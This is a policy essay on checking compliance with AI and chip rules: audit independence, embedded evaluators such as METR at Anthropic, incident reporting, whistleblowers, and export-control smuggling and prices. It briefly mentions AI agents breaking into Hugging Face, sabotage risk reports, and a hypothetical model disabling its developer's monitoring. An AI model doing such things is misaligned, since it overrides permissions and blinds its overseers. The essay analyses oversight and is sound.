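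Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. They randomly assigned 233 to a new audit system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, each factory got a randomly assigned auditor instead of choosing its own, and a central fund paid the auditors a flat fee. Engineers from technical colleges returned unannounced to a random sample of factories to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

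Engineers re-measured factories under the old system too, so the researchers could compare what auditors had written with what was coming out of the chimneys. These are the figures for particulate matter, the fine dust in smoke:

| Reading | According to the auditors | According to the re-measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% of factories | 59% |
| Just below it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

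The auditors' readings clustered just inside the limit, as tax returns can cluster at a threshold, but almost all of this clustering was fabricated. Anyone relying only on the auditors' reports would have concluded that the industry nearly always complied.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. The drop in pollution matters more, because better reports alone would not clean the air. Gujarat's regulator could impose severe penalties on extreme polluters, so factories had reason to worry about truthful reports.

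The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change had the largest effect. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI safety, because an engineer with the right instrument can measure the same chimney again. Two competent, honest teams can disagree about whether an AI model would help someone attack a power grid.

New York City's hiring law closely resembles the old Gujarat system. The employer chooses and pays the bias auditor, and nobody routinely repeats the calculation. The high impact ratios may be accurate, but Gujarat's factories also reported good numbers, so good numbers alone are not enough to establish that. A city official with the same applicant data could repeat a sample of the audits in an afternoon.

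### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Frontier developers have begun to admit outsiders voluntarily. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, has gone further than any other evaluator, and its work at Anthropic makes it possible to compare different levels of access to the same company.

In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. The following March, METR (2026) did the same for a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and judged that it presented most of its evidence clearly.

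METR's next review, in May 2026, was much more critical. It concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research (METR 2026). Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the models, and METR thought the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Readers of the published report could have made only some of these criticisms, because the report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, some of which METR had seen through other work with the company. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*).

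In these reviews, METR could identify weak arguments but could not reliably detect omitted facts, because it relied on Anthropic to supply the material. METR also said after the pilot that its methods would not be robust if a developer tried to game the review.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's, according to its own *An update on independent evaluators*. The company compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large American banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

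The first result came on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review that month, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

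In May, METR had said that Anthropic's evidence didn't support its conclusion. This time METR could compare the conclusion with the company's own data and say in which direction the conclusion was wrong. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. Nothing public shows that METR's work prompted the announcement.

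A company can understate something without hiding it. Staff writing a risk report in August may have older data than an evaluator has in November, or may define acceleration more narrowly. Anthropic also gave access to the people who corrected it, which a company trying to hide something would be unlikely to do.

The public version of METR's assessment omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, since methods for accelerating research are among the most valuable things a developer owns. But readers can't check METR's estimate as the engineers in Gujarat checked the auditors, so they have to trust METR, which Anthropic chose.

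OpenAI announced agreements in November with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The AI Office plans a workshop in January 2027 on what it calls embedded evaluation. It has asked experts on what grounds a developer might redact or delay a report, and whether reports should indicate what the developer removed and whether that affects the conclusions (European Commission's *Call for participants*). Such a statement would reveal no trade secrets, and it would let readers know how far to discount the rest of the report.

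Embedded evaluators also work only at companies that invite them. Developers with the most to hide are the least likely to invite them, so good reports from two companies are weak evidence about the others.

### Audits that the law requires

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The rest of the law, which resembles California's, takes effect at the start of 2027.

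Going by the Gujarat findings, audit reports will be too lenient if developers choose and pay their own auditors. Illinois could reduce this problem without taking over the audits by having a second team repeat a random tenth of each auditor's tests and publishing how often the results agreed. It could also ban auditors from selling other services to the developers they audit. Paying auditors from a central fund would be closer to the Gujarat experiment, but there are so few developers and qualified evaluators that random assignment would hardly be random. An auditor with only five possible customers also risks more by being harsh on one of them than an auditor with hundreds of factories to choose from.

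An auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework, whether the framework was adequate, or whether the company's models are dangerous. The first check is the easiest to sign off, and a company with a vague framework would pass it every year.

### Incident reports

Developers must also report when something goes wrong. California gives them 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours and set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

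These reports can sometimes be checked against a second party's records, as customs records can. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had its own logs and good reason to investigate, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident quiet for long. If a model disabled a monitoring system inside its developer's own network, there would be no outside record to check the developer's report against, just as there was none for the Danish taxpayers' self-reported income.

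Regulators can check how many incident reports describe events that outsiders didn't already know about. If a state receives 20 reports in a year and outsiders already knew about 19 of the incidents, developers are probably reporting mainly what they can't conceal, though they may have had almost no purely internal accidents. If half the reports describe incidents that nobody else could have discovered, the reporting duty is probably bringing in new information.

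A regulator could also compare the reports that one developer sends to different authorities. An incident that appears in New York's files but not in California's is worth investigating, although the states' definitions differ and the developer may have had no duty to tell California.

### Employees

Employees who work on a company's safety framework are the most likely to know whether the company follows it. A whistleblower can tell a regulator which document to ask for, which meeting never took place, or which test the company ran twice but reported only once. Without such help, officials requesting information have to guess what exists. An employee can also reveal staging, like that alleged in the Supermicro warehouse, when an inspector would see only the finished result.

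SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers or violations. It also forbids developers to punish employees who report them, but this protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It leaves out many who might notice a problem, such as a product engineer who knows that a safeguard was switched off to make the service faster. Other laws may protect that engineer, but the engineer would have to work out which ones before risking a career by reporting.

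高 reports that the AI Office has its own confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers and a complaint form for the public. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain about its developer through a third channel. They are promising informants because they receive part of the developer's documentation and can compare it with how the model behaves.

Companies can give employees financial reasons to stay quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported on them. Even without such an agreement, staff at a company preparing to sell shares to the public have a large financial interest in its reputation.

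An insider's accusation may be wrong, because an employee may know one team's work well and misunderstand the rest, or may be angry about something else. It is useful mainly because it is specific enough to check. A report that the company tested a model on a certain date and discarded the result gives the AI Office a reason to ask for that day's computer logs, which the company might never have thought to alter. The absence of reports is much less informative, since a regulator would see none at a careful company or at one where everybody is afraid to speak.

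## Telling deterrence from displacement

Analysts can estimate a rule's effect on total activity without searching for hidden activity, by comparing what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. They have to base that estimate on a place, a period or a forecast that the rule did not affect. The American chip controls suit this approach better than most AI rules because they have changed several times on known dates and because chips have prices.

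### Comparing prices in two countries

Analysts can also apply difference-in-differences, the method economists used to study Italy's ChatGPT ban, to the November 2026 rule on chips for overseas data centres with Chinese customers. 方 (2026) reports in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* that the price of renting a B300 inside China has risen nearly 10% since mid-November. In the United States the price fell about 7%, from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November.

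| B300 rental price (start = 100) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| United States | 100 | 93 | −7 |
| Difference | | | 17 |

The Chinese figures alone suggest that the rule raised prices by 10 points. American prices fell, so subtracting their change raises the estimate to 17. The method's main assumption, which economists call parallel trends, is that without the rule both prices would have moved by the same percentage. Nobody can test this directly, but it would be easier to believe if the two prices had moved together for months beforehand.

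Here the assumption probably fails, because the rule affected the comparison group too. The B300s that came up for resale after suppliers barred Chinese tenants would have pushed rents down outside China. If the rule caused the whole American fall, its effect on Chinese prices was 10 points, not 17. The dates also don't quite match, since the American comparison starts in October and the Chinese one in mid-November, when Chinese firms were already rushing to reserve capacity abroad.

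The direction of the change is still informative. China's stock of chips can't grow much in two weeks, so companies that lose capacity abroad and turn to the home market compete for the machines already there. Most of the computing power they used abroad does not move with them. This reasoning is weaker over a year, because smugglers and Chinese chipmakers have time to add machines.

### The H20 ban of 2025

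A natural experiment is a sudden change that researchers did not arrange but can learn from. One began on 9 April 2025, when the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected to lose a further $8 billion of H20 sales in the next quarter.

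That forecast estimates what Nvidia would have sold without the ban. Nvidia opposed the ban, but its forecast is in line with the previous quarter, when sales and blocked orders together came to $7.1 billion. Nvidia then reported no H20 revenue from China for the quarter that ended in late July, according to Fortune. The ban therefore removed roughly $10.5 billion of legal sales in three and a half months.

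The Financial Times traced $1 billion or more of smuggled chips from about the same period. Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US1 billion entered China despite US curbs*. If the figure is right, the smuggled chips were worth about a tenth of the lost legal trade.

In computing power it was worth about a third. Epoch AI puts the computing power of China's almost $18 billion of legal H20 imports at about 220,000 H100e. At that rate, the lost $10.5 billion would have bought about 128,000 H100e. Epoch AI counts the smuggled $1 billion as only 24,000 chips but 44,000 H100e, because many of them were B200s. (H100e ignores memory, which was the H20's strong point, so the comparison somewhat flatters the smuggled chips.)

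The displacement ratio uses only the rise in hidden activity, and smugglers were already active before April, so even a third is not the true ratio. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling in 2024 averages about 40,000 H100e a quarter. The table shows how much the ratio depends on that baseline and on the share of the trade the newspaper found.

| Assumption | Smuggled during the ban (H100e) | Would have been smuggled anyway | Rise | Displacement ratio |
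|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newspaper found everything, and nobody smuggled before | 44,000 | 0 | 44,000 | 34% |
| It found everything | 44,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 | 3% |
| It found half | 88,000 | 40,000 | 48,000 | 37% |
| It found a quarter | 176,000 | 40,000 | 136,000 | 106% |

The first two rows are hard to believe, since smuggling existed in 2024 and reporters seldom find every deal. The last row would mean that the ban slightly increased the computing power entering China, because buyers who lost a slow legal chip turned to fast illegal ones. The evidence doesn't rule this out. The table also leaves out companies that rented chips abroad or bought Chinese ones, and both would raise the ratio.

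The black market went quieter after the United States said in July 2025 that it would license H20 sales again, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. We would expect this if the ban had been driving some of the smuggling. The evidence would have been much more convincing if legal sales had then recovered while smuggling fell. But China restricted H20 imports itself, and Epoch AI says it is unclear whether the grey market rebounded when legal sales failed to resume.

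Much the same happened with the H200, a better chip. In 2026 the United States approved its sale to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them, but did not explain why. By then Beijing had restricted H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology.

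The H200 sales were less than a third of what Nvidia had expected from the weaker H20 in a single quarter of 2025. By 2026, then, the right counterfactual for an American ban was whatever trade Beijing would have allowed. An analyst who compares the ban with free trade instead will credit American controls with stopping sales that China would have blocked anyway.

### What black-market prices reveal

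Smuggled chips cost more in China than the same chips do in the United States. This premium pays for false papers, middlemen and the risk of prison, and it also reflects demand. Tom's Hardware gives the price of a rack of eight B200s in mid-2025. *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (快科技, 2026) covers B300 servers in June 2026, and *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) covers them in November 2026.

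| Date | Server | Price in China | Multiple of the US price |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | $420,000–490,000 | About 1.5 |
| June 2026 | B300 | About $1.1 million | About 2.75 |
| November 2026 | B300 | Up to $3.4 million | 5–6 |

The ratio to the American price is a better measure of the controls' effect than the price alone, because American prices rose too. A server that sold for $3.4 million in November, at five to six times the American price, would have cost $570,000–680,000 in the United States, up from about $400,000 in June. Dividing the November price by the June American price would give 8.5 and exaggerate the effect of the controls.

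The multiple also measures the cost the controls impose. At 1.5 times the American price, $100 million buys two-thirds as many servers as it would in the United States, and at 5.5 times it buys less than a fifth as many. However, these are asking prices and apply only to black-market buyers. A company that owns Huawei chips or rents servers in Malaysia has different costs.

A high premium also encourages smuggling. In mid-2025 a seller could make more than $100,000 on each rack. By November 2026 the price gap between the two countries was more than $2.7 million a server, so a smuggler could lose several shipments for each one that arrived and still make money.

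Prices alone can't show whether fewer chips are getting through, because growing demand raises them too. Analysts need to know what happened to the quantity:

| | Fewer chips sold | More chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| **Price rises** | Supply has shrunk, perhaps through enforcement | Demand has outgrown supply |
| **Price falls** | Buyers have found an alternative or lost interest | Smuggling has become easier |

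快科技 attributes the June rise mainly to the American crackdown on transshipment, which belongs in the top left cell. Some evidence on quantity supports this. According to 方, resellers in Shenzhen told reporters that B300 servers had sold out and buyers had to settle for older chips. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, found in June that servers with five-year-old A100s had tripled in price to as much as $82,000 and that buyers were repurposing gaming chips.

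Buyers who pay triple for old hardware are clearly short of new hardware, but that shortage could also arise if smuggling had grown and demand had grown faster. In late November, a week before the reports of empty shelves, Ferreira wrote that buyers could find a restricted chip in Shenzhen by asking the right person. A narrower gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade records would be just as ambiguous.

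Tighter supply is therefore the most likely explanation for at least part of the rise. The premium is good evidence that the controls make computing power much more expensive on the black market, but weaker evidence of how much computing power China goes without.

### Shares of the world's computing power

Lawmakers want to know whether export controls are holding back Chinese AI. "The best metrics are the numbers we don't have," Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, told TIME. Analysts use the available numbers, but none of them measures the controls' effect directly.

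One indicator is each country's share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. If smuggling and domestic production had made up for everything the export controls blocked, China would presumably have a larger share, given the size of its AI industry.

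The estimate relies on customs and production records, so it can miss chips smuggled under false labels. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents is about 3% of the world's stock. If the records had missed all of these chips, China's share would be about 13%. The share also depends on whether analysts count chips by location or by user. ChinaTalk includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and puts China's access at about an eighth of the world's total. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their figures on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China publishes little.

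A country's share of all AI computing capacity installed since 2022 also changes slowly. ChinaTalk uses a world total of 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The 2025 ban blocked H20s equal to 128,000 H100e, about 0.6% of that total, so a ban could work perfectly for a quarter and barely change the national share.

National totals may be the wrong thing to count. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory to match the best American ones. Ten per cent of 20 million H100 equivalents is two million, enough for four clusters of 500,000. But Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, report that China's chips are spread over dozens of developers.

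The main thing missing from all these figures is an estimate of what China's share would have been without the controls. The biggest buyers of AI chips are American cloud companies, so the United States would have a large share even with no controls. An analyst would need that estimate to attribute the difference between 72% and 10% to the controls.

### Huawei's output

Buyers cut off by American controls can all switch to Chinese chips only if Chinese factories can make enough of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make chips with the combined computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% across the range of the estimate. The main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor and which American controls also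 restrict.

These figures are strong evidence that Huawei can't replace Nvidia worldwide, but whether it can replace what Nvidia used to sell to China is a separate question. Huawei's 880,000 H100e is four times the computing power of all the H20s that China legally imported before the ban. Its chips perform worse in practice than on paper, partly because their software is less mature, but its output looks far more significant in this comparison than the 4% figure suggests.

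A count of Chinese-made chips also includes some evasion of the controls on parts. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips Huawei makes in 2026, a third, will use foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year, and estimates that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese memory.

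### The gap between models

The quality of Chinese models is the measure closest to the purpose of the controls. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

A gap of three months looks like failure if the aim was to keep China years behind. But a developer can narrow the gap without more chips, by using better algorithms, renting computing power abroad or distilling American models. The comparison also omits the stronger models that American laboratories have not released. And a shortage of chips may show up first in how many customers a company can serve or how many experiments it can run.

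Raschka's three-month figure would be the same whether the controls had widened the gap from zero or had no effect. Analysts might learn more by tracking the gap over time, especially after a sudden change in the rules, but distillation and new algorithms could also change the gap over the same period.

### Do bans cost the regulator its view?

Nvidia has long argued that the controls backfire. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, called them a failure that encourages China to build its own hardware. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as saying that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". ARPU's *Is Huawei a Real Threat to Nvidia’s AI Empire?* reports his warning that Huawei "has got China covered" if the controls continue. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed by aiproem, also argues that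 the controls pushed China towards developing whole systems of its own.

When Nvidia sells a licensed chip, American officials know the buyer's name and the quantity, and can attach conditions. They learn nothing about a smuggled chip until the smuggling is discovered, and Huawei's chips are sold without their involvement. A ban on licensed sales could therefore leave officials with clean export files but less knowledge of Chinese AI than before.

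Some of the evidence points to displacement. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 90% before the export controls to 50% by May 2025, according to Blablová and Rahman, who cite Huang for the later figure. By April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper, which Epoch AI attributes to the pause in Nvidia's official exports. Large Chinese companies have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to domestic chips, 方 reports.

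It is much less clear that selling more would have prevented the shift. China's government named hardware as a weakness in its 2017 AI plan, five years before the chip controls. Huawei's founder has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. When the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 and then its H200, Beijing restricted them. Nvidia could answer that Beijing did so because Washington had shown it could cut off supply at any time, and no data can show what China would have done if it had never felt threatened.

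Supporters of the controls reply that making the hidden flow smaller and more expensive is still a success. Chris McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written after the decision to allow H200 sales, that Huawei can't catch up and that the controls should stay. Even a large increase in smuggling might not let Huawei catch up. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory in 2028 as China could make, its output would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Blablová and Rahman take a middle position, that the controls don't stop Chinese companies from training leading models but make it much more costly.

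Both sides can be right, because they are measuring different things. If the aim is to limit China's total computing power, hidden chips count the same as visible ones, and a ban with a displacement ratio of 37% is a partial success. If the aim is to keep chips from the military or a few dangerous projects, who buys them matters more than the total, and even a small hidden flow can reach those buyers. CNAS judged in 2025 that smuggling was probably already large enough to undermine the controls significantly, which is a reason to doubt even the partial success.

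### When permission reveals more than a ban

Suppose a ban leaves 40 units of activity, all hidden. The regulator replaces it with a licence that requires reports and inspections, after which 100 units are visible and 10 are hidden. The regulator now sees 91% of the activity instead of none, but total activity has nearly tripled.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the monitoring prevents. If a hidden unit does harm *h* and a monitored one does harm *v*, the ban leads to 40*h* and the licence to 100*v* + 10*h*. The licence does less harm only if

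100*v* < 30*h*, or *v* < 0.3*h*

So a monitored chip has to be less than 30% as harmful as a hidden one. That is plausible if the worry is an unknown buyer, but not if the worry is China's total computing power, because a licensed chip works as well in a training run as a smuggled one.

The licence must also attract buyers who would otherwise hide their purchases. The lawful product has to be cheaper than the forbidden one and good enough to replace it, and the buyers' own government has to let them buy it. The H200 licences met these conditions poorly. Beijing blocked most imports, only ten companies had approval, and buyers who wanted a B300 kept paying a rising premium. Shenzhen dealers were still selling H200s to people who could not get anything newer.

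Reports from licensed buyers also have to be true. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve the sales faster. A hurried check could help explain how New Matrix, the company with the empty office, got its licence. If officials don't verify the buyers, licences put more chips on record, but regulators learn little about who uses them.

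Allowing use and monitoring it works better than a ban where one person's use does little harm and the ban is easy to get round. Once ChatGPT returned to Italy, people there no longer needed a VPN to use it. The privacy authority could again ask OpenAI about its Italian users, and the company's records would include them.
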